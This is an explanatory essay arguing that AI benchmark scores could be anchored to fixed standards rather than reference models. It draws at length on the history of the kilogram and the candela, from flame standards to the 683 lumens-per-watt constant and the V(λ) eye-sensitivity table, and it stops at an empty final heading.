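# Defining AI evaluation scores by fixed standards instead of reference models: what the history of the candela shows

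## Why does a measurement scale need something fixed?

AI evaluation measures what artificial intelligence systems can do. Companies and governments use the scores to compare AI models, track progress from year to year and decide whether a system is ready for use. The people who build an evaluation scale often choose a value for one or two models and place every other model relative to them. Anything whose value is chosen is called the scale's anchor, and an AI model used as an anchor is called a reference model.

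People once measured light in much the same way. According to NIST's *Candela*, different countries defined their units of brightness by a flame produced in a set way, often a candle. The modern unit, the candela, is defined by a constant with an agreed exact value. The change took about a century and measurement specialists documented it well, so it is a useful precedent for anyone who wants AI scores to keep their meaning over time.

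### Units, and how they reach a grocery store

A quantity is a property that has a size, such as the mass of an apple or the speed of a train. Its value consists of a number and a unit. *The International System of Units*, the reference text published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), describes a unit as a particular example of the quantity that serves as a reference, and the number as the ratio of the measured value to that example. A train moving at 25 metres per second is also moving at 90 kilometres per hour, and both numbers are right. People choose by agreement which example serves as the unit. The *measurement unit* entry in the field's official vocabulary, by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), describes a unit as "defined and adopted by convention".

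A series of comparisons links a grocery store's scale to an agreement reached near Paris. *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes these comparisons. An inspector tests the store's scale with weights of 1, 2 and 5 pounds. The state's laboratory periodically compares those weights with a better set that never leaves the building. It compares that set with reference weights from NIST, which NIST checks against the official kilogram.

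Metrologists call this property traceability. JCGM's *metrological traceability* defines it as the possibility of relating a result to a reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations". Each calibration compares something with a standard of known value and adds some uncertainty. According to NIST's *Kilogram*, a laboratory can compare one 1-kilogram weight with another to a few parts in a billion, but a milligram weight at the far end of a chain from the same kilogram has an uncertainty of a few parts in ten thousand. JCGM notes that an intact chain does not rule out mistakes, and that the record must include the time at which the reference was in use, which matters because references can change.

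The chain starts with a definition, which states what the unit is. A realisation is a procedure that produces or measures the unit in practice. The metre, for instance, is defined as the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, and laboratories may realise it with any sound experiment that connects a length to the speed of light. An artefact standard is a particular object that defines a unit, so the object is both the definition and its only perfect realisation. BIPM acknowledges that this is "simple and clear", but adds that objects can be lost or damaged, or can change.

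### The kilogram that could not change

From 1889 to 2019 the kilogram was the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype, which BIPM kept in a vault. Manufacturers made forty similar cylinders at about the same time, and most went to countries as national prototypes. The countries sent their cylinders back at long intervals for comparison.

By the second round of comparisons, in 1946, the copies' masses had, on average, drifted from the prototype's. The third round, from 1989 to 1991, confirmed the divergence, and BIPM gives a median difference of about 25 micrograms (millionths of a gram) for the original national prototypes. The journalist Wei-Haas (2019), in *The kilogram is forever changed. Here's why that matters*, puts the total gap between the prototype and its copies at about 50 micrograms, almost the mass of a grain of salt. That is five parts in a hundred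 million of a kilogram.

A balance only compares two objects, so a gap of 50 micrograms between the prototype kilogram and a copy could mean that the prototype had lost 50 micrograms, that the copy had gained 50, or that each had changed by part of that amount. Because the prototype was exactly one kilogram by definition, the copies had gained mass on paper, even if the prototype had physically lost it. Wei-Haas points out that if someone had filed a corner off the cylinder, it would still have weighed one kilogram, and kilograms everywhere else would have had to be adjusted. In 1995 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the assembly of states that decides on units, acknowledged the "fundamental impossibility of drawing definite conclusions" from the comparisons about the long-term stability of the prototype and its copies (CGPM, 1995).

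In the last comparison before the redefinition, Stock, Barat, Davis and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram*, weighed the prototype against its six official copies. The differences had changed by an average of only 1 microgram since the third round, so the prototype's apparent earlier loss of mass had not continued. All seven cylinders could still have changed mass together, since they were made of the same alloy and stored and cleaned in the same way, and weighing them against each other would not reveal it. The larger problem was that BIPM's everyday working standards had all lost mass relative to the prototype, and the unit that BIPM maintained with them was off by 35 micrograms. A laboratory that sent in a perfectly stable weight could therefore have received a changed value for it because of drift, a change in the reported number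 that does not come from a change in the thing being measured.

The conference's new definition came into force in 2019. It fixes the exact value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, and the kilogram follows from that value and the definitions of the metre and the second. The mass of the old cylinder now has to be measured, like that of any other object. On the day the definition changed, its mass was still one kilogram, but with an uncertainty of 10 micrograms.

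Realisations of the new kilogram do not yet agree as well as metrologists would like. Ten institutes took part in the latest comparison. Most used Kibble balances, which weigh an object against an electromagnetic force, and the others used silicon spheres whose atoms they can in effect count. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2025) therefore sets a common value to use from March 2026. It lowers masses traceable to the old cylinder by a total of 12 micrograms, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. Since the correction is smaller than its uncertainty, it is poor evidence that the cylinder has changed mass. But nobody could have made such a correction before 2019, because the cylinder defined the kilogram and the claim that it was 12 micrograms off had no meaning. Now the realisations can be wrong, and metrologists can improve them without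 changing the definition.

### What an AI score is

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking a model's answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives typical results, such as a model answering 430 of 500 questions or winning 62% of its matches. Most readers take such results as a sign of a property that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or coding ability, and care little about the questions themselves. Scores come in several forms, which differ in how much someone has to decide before calculating one.

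A raw percentage needs the fewest things fixed. A model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly scores 86%, zero means no correct answers, and the score doesn't depend on any other model. But it applies only to that set of questions. If the benchmark's makers replace the easy questions with hard ones, the same model may score 40%. There is also no reason to think that going from 50% to 60% represents the same gain in ability as going from 86% to 96%.

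A fitted score tries to get past this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the questions together. The usual tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability on that question. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance. Because questions have difficulties of their own, models that answered different but overlapping sets of questions can appear on one scale.

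Ratings from pairwise comparisons dispense with marks altogether. Two models respond to the same request, a person or another AI model picks the better response, and a statistical procedure turns the wins and losses into numbers. In a Bradley-Terry rating, often reported as "Elo" after the chess system, the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. By the chess convention a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

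chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A model that wins 62% of its matches against another is, on this rule, 85 points ahead of it.

### Why the data cannot supply the anchor

Suppose model A beats model B 62% of the time, and B beats model C 75% of the time. The rule converts these rates into rating gaps of 85 and 191 points, so it predicts that A will beat C 83% of the time. Each column of ratings below fits these rates equally well.

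| | C set to 0 | 100 added to each | C set to 1000 | All doubled, with 800 in place of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 276 | 376 | 1276 | 552 |
| Model B | 191 | 291 | 1191 | 382 |
| Model C | 0 | 100 | 1000 | 0 |
| Predicted: A beats C | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

Adding 100 to every rating leaves the gaps between ratings unchanged, and the prediction depends only on those gaps. A million more matches would measure the gaps more precisely, but every column would still be as good as the others because the data don't determine where zero is. As with the kilogram, comparisons show only how things stand relative to each other, so someone has to decide where the numbers start.

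The size of the step is also free, but changing it requires changing the rule too. Under the old rule, a gap of 170 points means that A beats B 73% of the time, so doubling the ratings alone would make the predictions wrong. Doubling the 400 in the rule, which is also a convention, restores them. Item response theory has the same freedom. An ability of 2, a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination (a) of 1 give a 73% chance of success, as do values of 102, 101 and 1, or 4, 2 and one half.

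The builder of a fitted scale therefore has to choose a zero and a step size, and there are several ways to do so. One is to set the average of all rated models to zero, but this works badly because a model's score can change whenever another model is added. In the first column of the table the average is 156, so A would score 120. If a strong new model is added at 600, the average rises to 267 and A's score drops to 9, although A hasn't changed. Assigning fixed values to particular models avoids this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with two models for its Capabilities Index, a combined scale fitted to many benchmarks. Two fixed points are enough to set both the zero and the step.

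### Zero, unit and procedure

Whether people can choose a scale's zero as well as the size of its unit depends on the quantity. Mass has a natural zero, so people only have to agree on the size of the unit. A degree Celsius is the same size as a kelvin, the scientific unit of temperature, but the Celsius scale starts 273.15 kelvins higher. Because the Celsius zero is chosen rather than natural, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. AI ratings can likewise be compared by their differences but not their ratios, so a rating of 1400 does not indicate twice the ability of a rating of 700.

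The measurement procedure also has to stay fixed, and it is the easiest of the three to overlook. Even the metal kilogram depended on a set procedure. According to BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021), the guide to realising the unit, the old definition refers to the prototype's mass immediately after a prescribed cleaning. When Stock and colleagues carried out that cleaning, it removed 16.8 micrograms, more than the entire correction that laboratories adopted in 2026.

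For an AI benchmark, the procedure includes the questions, the wording and layout of the prompts, the tools a model may use, and whoever or whatever marks the answers. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that changing the format, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can substantially alter a model's responses, and that many models favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list. Marking matters just as much. Suppose the judge in the example above starts deciding one match in five by coin toss. A's win rate against B falls from 62% to just under 60%, and the gap between them shrinks from 85 points to 68. Neither model has changed, C can still be fixed at zero, and the rule still uses 400, but the step has shrunk because the odds that give it meaning came from a different procedure.

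One reference model can set the zero of a scale, and a second can set the size of its unit. Their scores are then correct by definition, whatever happens to the models, just as the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram always had a mass of exactly one kilogram. The definition of the candela does not depend on a particular lamp, which raises the question of whether an AI score can be defined without naming a particular model.

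## How did the unit of light move from candles to a fixed constant?

For most of its history, the unit of light depended on a particular flame or lamp, and on the country where it burned. Britain's unit came from gas lighting, through the Metropolitan Gas Act of 1860, which defined candlepower as the light of a candle that was made of pure spermaceti (a wax from the heads of sperm whales), weighed a sixth of a pound (76 grams) and burned 120 grains (7.8 grams) an hour. Scientists could trust that colleagues abroad meant the same thing by most base units, but Kean, in *Where International Standard Units Come From, Part Three*, singles out light as the big exception.

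### Matching two lights by eye

The eye is poor at judging how bright a lamp is, because it adapts to the light around it. It is much better at telling whether two neighbouring patches look equally bright. Observers therefore lit one patch with the candle and the patch beside it with the lamp under test, then moved one of the two sources until the patches matched. Light from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so the two distances gave the answer:

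candlepower of lamp = candlepower of standard × (distance of lamp / distance of standard)²

A gas lamp that matches a candle from four times the distance gives 16 candlepower. An observer who stops at 4.1 times the distance gets 16.8, so a small misjudgement causes a 5% error. Differences in colour made the comparison less reliable, because it is hard to judge when a yellow patch and a whiter one are equally bright.

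Any fault in the candle also caused an error in the measurement. If the candle burned 3% too dim, every lamp an inspector measured against it got a reading about 3% too high, which is drift in the sense used for the kilogram. Most of the history that follows consists of attempts to find a steadier light to measure lamps against.

### Flames made to a recipe

Two candles could satisfy the 1860 act and still differ because, according to NIST, makers varied the wick and the wax. French photometrists instead used the Carcel lamp, an oil lamp with a burner and chimney of set dimensions. It counted as the standard when it burned 42 grams of colza oil in an hour with a flame 40 millimetres high. This specification controlled more of the flame than the British one, but it still relied on a natural product, oil pressed from seeds.

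The next lamps burned simpler chemicals. In England, Vernon-Harcourt built one that burned pentane, a volatile hydrocarbon, and the National Physical Laboratory kept it as the British standard. Japan also switched from the candle to a pentane lamp, according to *Standards for the SI Base Units*, a page by its national measurement institute, NMIJ. In 1884, the German engineer Friedrich von Hefner-Alteneck introduced a lamp that burned amyl acetate on a wick 8 millimetres across, and the user adjusted the flame to 40 millimetres high. Germany's gas industry adopted this lamp in 1890, and its electrical engineers followed in 1897.

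Even a well-specified Hefner lamp gave a light that varied with the air in the room. Each extra litre of water vapour in a cubic metre of air dimmed the flame by about half a percent. Air pressure had a smaller effect, roughly a tenth of a percent for every 10 millimetres on a mercury barometer. A careful laboratory measured both and corrected its result to agreed normal conditions. The correction could differ by several percent between a dry winter day and a humid summer one, so the unit depended on a hygrometer and a formula as well as on the lamp.

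### The international candle and its stored lamps

A unit defined by a recipe for a lamp survives the loss of any one lamp, because another laboratory can build a new one. An electric lamp with a carbon filament burns steadily at a set current whatever the weather, and laboratories can post it to each other, but nobody can write a recipe for its brightness. A laboratory has to measure the lamp against a flame, then store it and trust that its brightness won't change.

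The United States took this route early. When the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, began work on light in about 1903, it set up a group of carbon-filament lamps as the national reference and took their values from Hefner flames. By NIST's account, the Bureau then compared such lamps with the flame standards of Germany, France and England, both in Washington and at laboratories in those countries, to determine the relative sizes of the four national units. In 1909 Britain, France and the United States agreed on a common unit, the international candle, and maintained it with carbon-filament lamps.

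Germany kept the Hefner candle, which was about nine-tenths as large as the international candle. Any competent laboratory could rebuild the Hefner unit, whereas the international candle was maintained only by a particular set of lamps. Two German industries had also adopted the Hefner unit, and Austria and the Scandinavian countries used it too. Those were probably reasons enough to keep it, and the German position was technically respectable. According to *Historical context of the SI*, a standard that depended on the stability of incandescent lamps could only be provisional.

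Filament lamps change as they burn. As late as the 1970s, an improved halogen lamp at the Bureau aged by 1 to 2% in a hundred hours of use, according to the minutes in BIPM's *Comité Consultatif de Photométrie et Radiométrie* (1975). Laboratories could slow this by rarely lighting their best lamps, and they could check the lamps against each other. But as with the kilogram's cylinders, comparing lamps of the same make would not reveal a change they all shared.

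### Violle's platinum

The French physicist Jules Violle had already proposed a better unit, the light from one square centimetre of platinum at its melting point. A pure metal stays at one temperature while it melts or freezes, so the experimenter doesn't have to set the temperature or even know it. Platinum is also the same element everywhere, and the unit wouldn't depend on the design of a lamp.

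NIST dates Violle's proposal to 1879, while LNE, France's national measurement laboratory, dates it to 1881. The two dates probably refer to different steps. Violle published work on platinum in the journal of the French Academy of Sciences in 1879, and an international congress of electricians in Paris took up the search for a unit of light in 1881. The 1881 date is safer for the proposal of a unit.

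The proposal was sound in principle but failed in the laboratory. NIST attributes the failure to the methods of the time, which made the standard hard for other experimenters to reproduce. Part of the problem was the bare metal surface. The light from hot metal depends on its temperature and the state of its surface, so a trace of impurity or a thin film changes the brightness even when the temperature is right.

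Physicists solved that problem with a blackbody, an ideal object that absorbs all the light that falls on it and whose glow depends only on its temperature. No material does this perfectly, but a small hole in a hollow body comes close, because light that enters bounces around inside until the walls absorb it. Waidner and Burgess, at the Bureau of Standards, suggested in 1908 placing such a cavity in freezing platinum, and by 1931 their successors had built one. They lowered a narrow ceramic tube into molten platinum, let the metal cool, and measured the light from the tube's mouth while the platinum froze. The platinum had supplied the light in Violle's scheme, but now it only kept the tube at the right temperature, so the state of its surface no longer mattered.

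### From the new candle to the candela

In 1933 the national laboratories accepted the platinum blackbody in principle. A consultative committee on photometry, the measurement of light as people see it, handled the details and advised the international committee that supervises BIPM. Its minutes for June 1937, in BIPM's *Comité Consultatif de Photométrie* (1937), show that much of the work was diplomatic. The delegates resolved that from 1 January 1940 the unit would be set so that a blackbody at platinum's freezing point has a brightness of 60 units per square centimetre. Dziobek said Germany would accept the unit if all the other countries did. Yoneda, for Japan, thought the research was not advanced enough and suggested waiting until 1940. He telegraphed home, but the conditions he received were worded too briefly to interpret with confidence, and he abstained. Zwikker, from Delft, spoke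 for the small nations, which had suffered from the lack of a common unit.

The delegates considered naming the unit "universal candle", "platinum candle", "unified candle" or "candle '37" before they settled on "new candle", which each country could translate.

Colour was a harder problem. Freezing platinum glows a warm yellow, much like the old flames and carbon filaments, and that likeness had counted in its favour. Newer tungsten lamps ran hotter and looked whiter, so an observer could not match them directly with the platinum standard. The committee decided to place a blue filter in front of one of the two sources to make both halves of the photometer's screen the same colour. Walsh, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, pointed out that this was only the best method then known, and the resolution adopts it only for the present. So the new unit still needed an agreed procedure for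 comparing commercial lamps with the platinum standard.

War delayed the changeover planned for 1940. Germany nevertheless switched from the Hefner candle to the new candle in July 1942, before the unit had full international standing. According to BIPM's *Historical perspective*, the supervising committee promulgated the new candle in 1946, the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM) ratified it and renamed it the candela in 1948, and the conference made it a base unit in 1954.

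The conference amended the wording in 1967. The 1946 text, as LNE quotes it, gives only the brightness of the blackbody at the temperature of solidifying platinum. The 1967 text defines the candela as the intensity, in the perpendicular direction, of 1/600,000 of a square metre of blackbody at that temperature, under a pressure of 101,325 newtons per square metre. The earlier value of 60 candelas per square centimetre implies the same area, one-sixtieth of a square centimetre per candela. Adding the pressure fixed an omission, because the temperature at which platinum freezes depends on it.

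### What went wrong with the platinum standard

In principle, the 1948 candela did not depend on individual lamps. In 1975 William Blevin, of Australia's National Measurement Laboratory, and Bruce Steiner, of the US Bureau of Standards, reviewed how it had worked in practice and found serious problems. Their paper is among the documents in BIPM's volume for that year.

Agreement among the national units of light did not clearly improve over two decades of practice. When BIPM first compared the units in 1948, the results from six laboratories spread over 2.0% for lamps at about the freezing point of platinum and 1.0% for somewhat hotter ones. In 1969, with eight laboratories, the spread was 1.6% for the cooler lamps and 2.4% for gas-filled lamps at 2,859 kelvins, which were closer to what industry used.

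One reason is that laboratories seldom realised the candela from platinum. The apparatus was awkward to build and run, and a blackbody at platinum's freezing point had few other uses. In the 1969 comparison, none of the eight laboratories used a scale it had realised since the previous comparison in 1961, and the American and British scales dated from before 1940. Between realisations, each laboratory kept its candela in a set of lamps, as laboratories had earlier kept the international candle.

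Most laboratories realised the candela with a simple form of blackbody, which a working group found tended to make the unit smaller than its definition required. The group's chairman put the total error at between 0.4% and 1.5% for seven laboratories, with an average of 0.9%, but most of them were reluctant to correct for it. Agreement between laboratories was therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it looked, since they could all be nearly 1% out in the same direction. One laboratory built a more elaborate apparatus to avoid these errors. Its precision improved, but the platinum became seriously contaminated.

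Modern lamps also burned hundreds of degrees hotter than freezing platinum, so laboratories compared the two in steps, using intermediate vacuum lamps. Blevin and Steiner complained that laboratories therefore spent much of their effort on vacuum lamps. The larger spread in 1969 for the hotter lamps suggests that some of the disagreement arose during these intermediate comparisons.

Platinum's freezing temperature was also uncertain, and revisions of the international temperature scale changed the calculated link between the candela and the watt, the unit of power. With platinum freezing at 2,045 kelvins, one watt of green light came to 671 lumens (the lumen is the unit for the total light that a source gives out). With platinum freezing at 2,041 kelvins, it came to 687 lumens, more than 2% higher. LNE writes that the revisions made the candela itself vary, but that is not quite right for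 the definition, because platinum freezes at the same physical temperature whatever number the scale gives it.

### The case for starting from the watt

In the 1930s few people minded about the conversion between light units and power units, since photometrists wanted a steady source and did not much care whether theory could predict its power. By the 1970s the conversion mattered a great deal, because lamps came in many colours and the television, photography and electronics industries wanted measurements wavelength by wavelength. Blevin and Steiner put the uncertainty in the conversion at about 2% and called it intolerable.

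Laboratories had meanwhile become good at measuring the power of light directly. In an electrically calibrated radiometer, light falls on a blackened disc and warms it. The experimenter then blocks the light and passes an electric current through a heater on the disc until the disc is just as warm. The electrical power, which is easy to measure, equals the power of the light the disc absorbed. With a filter that imitates the eye's agreed sensitivity to each colour, the instrument measures visible light without a standard lamp or flame. Blevin's laboratory had just used this method for its first realisation of the candela and had never built a platinum blackbody.

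The proposal was to fix, by agreement, the number of lumens in one watt of light at a single green frequency. The watt was already defined in terms of the metre, kilogram and second, so photometry would no longer need a primary source of light. Each laboratory could realise the candela by any method it chose, including the platinum method. Blevin and Steiner expected the Bureau's stated uncertainty for luminous intensity, relative to the international units, to fall immediately from more than 4% to about 1%.

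Blevin and Steiner also considered objections to a new definition. One was that it might not make laboratories agree any better in the short run. Recent measurements supported this concern, with values for the number of lumens in a watt ranging from 676 to 687, a spread of 1.6%, about the same as the spread among the lamps in 1969. Blevin and Steiner replied that agreement would at least be no worse, and that a wider choice of methods would improve it in time. Another option was to wait until thermometrists had measured platinum's temperature precisely enough to settle the conversion without changing the definition. Blevin and Steiner did not want photometry to depend on progress in thermometry, and they added that even if the temperature were known perfectly, platinum would still be a very roundabout way to state the relation between a lumen and a watt.

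### Choosing a number in 1977

The committee accepted the principle in 1975 but split evenly over whether it was ready to adopt a value, so it gave the laboratories two years to name a preferred value. It also decided that the new unit should follow the candelas that laboratories actually maintained with their lamps rather than the platinum definition, because nobody knew how closely the two agreed.

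When the members met again in September 1977, some were still uneasy. According to the minutes in BIPM's *Comité Consultatif de Photométrie et Radiométrie* (1977), Bauer, from the West German laboratory, thought a redefinition premature until new comparisons had reduced the uncertainty between national scales. Jones, from the British laboratory, warned that laboratories might reproduce the new unit less well than the old one, because measurements on standard lamps and on blackbodies of known temperature gave values about 1.5% apart. The British, German and Japanese laboratories had all seen this discrepancy, and nobody could explain it.

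Terrien, BIPM's director, answered that ease of realisation was not the main consideration when defining a unit. He saw little hope of improving the platinum realisation much, whereas the new definition would allow other methods. Blevin added that no country would have to change its scale immediately, because laboratories could keep using their lamps for a time. The committee then unanimously confirmed the redefinition, although the 1.5% was still unexplained.

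The stated preferences ran from 681 lumens per watt in South Africa to 684 in the United States, and several laboratories asked for 683. Terrien called 683 a satisfactory compromise, and the committee adopted it. A calculation from the newly accepted freezing temperature of platinum, 2,042 kelvins, also gave 683, which provided some independent support. However, Canada's laboratory, which had corrected its platinum standard for the known errors, found 675 using its own candela and 682 using the average of the national candelas. By that measurement, the lamps whose values the committee wanted to preserve differed by about 1% from a carefully corrected platinum standard.

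Blevin and Steiner had also wanted to replace the candela with the lumen as the base unit, arguing that total light output is easier to understand than intensity in one direction. The committee backed this proposal in both years. Terrien objected that replacing a base unit, rather than redefining it, would harm the reputation of the international system, and he doubted that the proposal would be approved. The members therefore prepared a fallback that kept the candela, and the conference adopted it.

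### The 1979 definition and its first results

CGPM (1979) replaced the platinum standard, giving as its first reason the "excessive divergences" between realisations of that standard. It redefined the candela as the luminous intensity, in a given direction, of a source that emits light of a single frequency, 540 × 10¹² hertz, with a radiant intensity (power per unit of solid angle) of 1/683 watt per steradian. It also cancelled the 1946 definition and its later amendment. The conference accepted a shift of about 3% in the scale for night-vision measurements so that one definition could cover both day and night vision. In a companion resolution, CGPM (1979) ordered international comparisons to check how uniform measurements would be under the new definition.

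Laboratories could keep using light sources after the change. *The NIST Detector-Based Luminous Intensity Scale* (Cromer, Eppeldauer and colleagues, 1996) reports that most national laboratories turned to detectors with filters, but the US Bureau kept deriving its candela from a blackbody, now at the freezing point of gold. The Bureau used several groups of lamps to transfer the value to customers. The final uncertainty was 0.8%, much of it from the gold's temperature, and the ageing of the lamps further limited accuracy. In 1990 a revised temperature scale lowered the official freezing point of gold by a quarter of a kelvin, which shifted the American scale of luminous intensity by about 0.35% although no lamp had changed.

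In the early 1990s, with the definition of the candela unchanged, NIST replaced that chain with eight photometers, each made of a silicon detector, a filter and an aperture of known area. Calibrations of standard lamps now had an uncertainty of 0.46%. The photometers also aged, though more slowly than lamps in use, and Cromer and colleagues concluded that the photometers needed recalibration every year.

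## What does the candela's definition fix, and what does it leave to agreement?

The 1979 definition ties the candela to the watt only at one frequency of green light, 540 × 10¹² hertz. Lamps emit many frequencies, so photometrists also need a rule for weighing red and blue light against green. They use V(λ), an agreed table of how strongly a standard human eye responds to each wavelength in daylight. It dates from 1924 and draws on studies of about 250 people.

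### The status of 683

The wording changed in 2019, as did the kilogram's. The current text, in BIPM's *SI unit*, fixes the luminous efficacy (Kcd) of light at that green frequency, which is the amount of visible light per watt of power, at exactly 683 lumens per watt. A lumen is the light that a source of one candela emits into one steradian, so the old and new wordings describe the same unit. In BIPM's *CCPR Report to the CCU*, the committee on photometry called the change a reformulation and "not a redefinition".

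The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which sets standards for light and colour, announced that all SI units now rest on "seven constants that describe the natural world" (CIE, 2019). That is true of the speed of light, which doesn't depend on human vision, but it is less accurate for Kcd, which connects power to human vision and whose size goes back to the brightness of a candle. BIPM is more careful in the preface to its reference text on the SI, where it writes only that fundamental constants of nature are among the seven, and gives the Planck constant and the speed of light as examples. It calls Kcd a "technical constant", a term that the Hong Kong Innovation and Technology Commission's *Luminous Intensity (the candela, cd)* repeats.

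Physicists could nevertheless calculate a value for it before 1979. The platinum definition gave the brightness of a blackbody as 600,000 candelas per square metre, and Planck's radiation law gives the power that such a body emits at each wavelength. Weighting that power by V(λ) and adding it up gives the number of watts that count as light, so

lumens per watt = 600,000 / ∫ L(λ) V(λ) dλ

where L(λ) is the power at each wavelength, per square metre and per steradian. With platinum freezing at 2,042 kelvins, the integral comes to about 878 watts, and the answer is 683. Less than 0.3% of the radiation from the cavity counts, because most of it is infrared. The number therefore depends on the choice of 60 candelas per square centimetre, on the freezing point of platinum and on the eye table. A different choice in 1937 or 1924 would have produced a different constant.

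### From watts to lumens

To find the light output of a real source, a photometrist takes its power at each wavelength, multiplies by V(λ), adds up the results and multiplies by 683. Cromer and colleagues write this as

luminous flux = 683 × ∫ Φ(λ) V(λ) dλ

where Φ(λ) is the power in watts per nanometre. V(λ) has no unit. It reaches its maximum of 1 at 555 nanometres and falls towards zero at the violet and red ends of the spectrum. According to BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the candela* (2019), the guide to realising the unit, the table runs from 360 to 830 nanometres in steps of one nanometre, and users must draw straight lines between the entries.

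A green laser pointer with a power of 1 milliwatt makes a simple example, because all its light has nearly the same wavelength and the integral shrinks to one multiplication. Most such pointers emit at 532 nanometres, where V(λ) is 0.885:

0.001 watt × 683 × 0.885 = 0.604 lumens

At 555 nanometres, the same power would give 0.683 lumens. A red pointer at 650 nanometres, where V(λ) is 0.107, gives 0.073 lumens, about an eighth as much as the green pointer.

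The candela measures how much of this light goes in a given direction. If the green pointer's beam is a cone one milliradian wide, its intensity is roughly 770,000 candelas. The same light spread evenly in all directions would have an intensity of 0.05 candela.

The frequency in the definition corresponds to a wavelength of 555.017 nanometres in standard air, slightly off the table's peak at 555 nanometres. A strict calculation therefore gives 683.002 lumens per watt at the peak. NIST rounds this to 683 and calls the error negligible. The definition uses a frequency because the wavelength of a given light depends on the air it passes through.

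### Whose eyes V(λ) describes

Several laboratories had measured the eye's sensitivity by 1920, and their results disagreed. The president of the CIE's American committee asked the Bureau of Standards for a new study, which General Electric helped pay for. Gibson and Tyndall published the results in 1923 as *Visibility of Radiant Energy*.

An observer looked at a small disc of light split into two halves, whose wavelengths were close enough that their colours looked almost the same. The experimenters measured how much they had to dim one half to make the two equally bright. They then moved along the spectrum in small steps and multiplied the ratios together, so that they could compare green with red without matching the two directly. They divided the results by the power at each wavelength to get the sensitivity curve. The method avoids the hardest visual judgements, but it depends on a chain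 of small matches adding up to a valid large one, and an error that recurs at each step builds up along the chain.

Gibson and Tyndall tested 52 people, 38 of whom continued into the deeper blue and red. They compared their results with six other large studies, which had between 13 and 125 observers each, and V(λ) is not the average of their own 52. With overlaps removed, the studies had a little over 250 observers in total, most of them probably American. One study tested 20 Japanese observers, and Gibson and Tyndall judged that the average Japanese eye was probably not appreciably different.

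The recommended curve was a compromise. Gibson and Tyndall started from an existing curve by the American Illuminating Engineering Society and raised it in the green, where most of the data lay higher. This alone would have shifted the curve's balance towards the blue, so they also raised it in the orange and red, where the data allowed it. They wanted the light of a carbon-filament lamp, weighted by the curve, to have an average wavelength of 581.6 nanometres, the value found in an earlier experiment with a coloured solution. Carbon-filament lamps were the standards of luminous intensity at the time, and they influenced a curve that stayed in use after they were replaced.

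Individuals varied a great deal. Some observers who took part in more than one study produced very different curves, and Gibson and Tyndall did not think ordinary errors of observation could explain every case. Differences in disc size probably caused part of the disagreement between studies. Gibson and Tyndall's disc was 3 degrees across, while an earlier American study used a larger one and found lower sensitivity to orange and red.

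### Why photometrists keep an imperfect table

The CIE adopted the curve in 1924, and the international committee for weights and measures followed in 1933. By then, its values for violet light were known to be uncertain. Gibson and Tyndall had taken them from the society "for lack of any good reason for changing them" and warned that they were tentative. Hardis, in a later NIST history also titled *Visibility of Radiant Energy*, reports that they were too low. Deane Judd, a colour scientist at the Bureau, proposed a corrected curve in 1951, but laboratories and industry had adopted the old one so thoroughly that the correction never came into wide use.

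Keeping the old table made sense for most lamps of the time. An incandescent lamp emits little violet light, and V(λ) is close to zero in the violet, so a better curve would barely have changed the result, but it would have made every earlier measurement slightly incompatible with every later one. The case for the old table is weaker for a violet LED, which emits nearly all its light where the table is least accurate.

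The CIE has since added tables for other conditions and left the original in place. CIE (2023) lists V(λ) for daylight vision, one table for night vision, a family for the twilight range between them, and one for daylight vision over a wider field of 10 degrees. The definition of the candela names none of them. Whichever table a photometrist chooses, BIPM's general formula divides its values by its value at 540 × 10¹² hertz, so one watt at that frequency always gives 683 lumens.

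Fixing the value at 555 nanometres pushes the peak of the night scale up to about 1,700 lumens per watt, because in the dark the eye is most sensitive at about 507 nanometres and only 40% as sensitive at 555. A milliwatt of light at 507 nanometres is therefore 1.7 lumens on the night scale and about 0.3 lumens on the day scale. Both figures are correct, so a number of lumens means little unless the reader knows which table the photometrist used. By custom, it is the day table, V(λ), unless otherwise stated.

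Since 2007, responsibility has been formally divided between the committee for weights and measures, which handles the units, and the CIE, which handles the eye tables. The CIE could replace V(λ) without changing the definition of the candela. The value of nearly every real lamp would then change, though a pure green source at the defining frequency would keep its value. Fixing an AI score by a constant would raise the same problem. The constant would set the size of the unit, but somebody would still have to decide how much each kind of task counts.

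### The assumption that colours add up

The formula for luminous flux also assumes that the contributions of different wavelengths add. If the green pointer and the red pointer shine on the same spot, the total is 0.604 + 0.073 = 0.677 lumens. This property, called additivity, makes photometry practical. A laboratory can calculate a lamp's lumens from one measurement of its spectrum, and a lighting designer can add the output of two lamps without asking anyone to look at them together.

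Hardis writes that the eye responds nonlinearly to combinations of narrow-band lights, and that perceived brightness can differ markedly from what the V(λ) curve predicts. A better curve would not solve this, because no single table of weights can describe a response in which the effect of one colour depends on the others present. The problem mattered less in the 1920s, when most lamps had broad, smooth spectra. Lasers, LEDs and the phosphors in fluorescent lamps have made it more important.

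The results also depend on how people compare the lights. Gibson and Tyndall noted that when most people try to match white directly with red, green or blue, the result is "subject to enormous uncertainty". Observers can instead view two lights in rapid alternation and adjust one until the flicker is least noticeable. Under suitable conditions, this gave about the same average results as matching in small steps of colour. V(λ) summarises judgements made in these two controlled ways, on a small field of moderate brightness. The lumen is therefore best understood as a measure of light weighted by an agreed table, which usually, but not always, tracks how bright things look.

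### Measuring a candela with a radiometer

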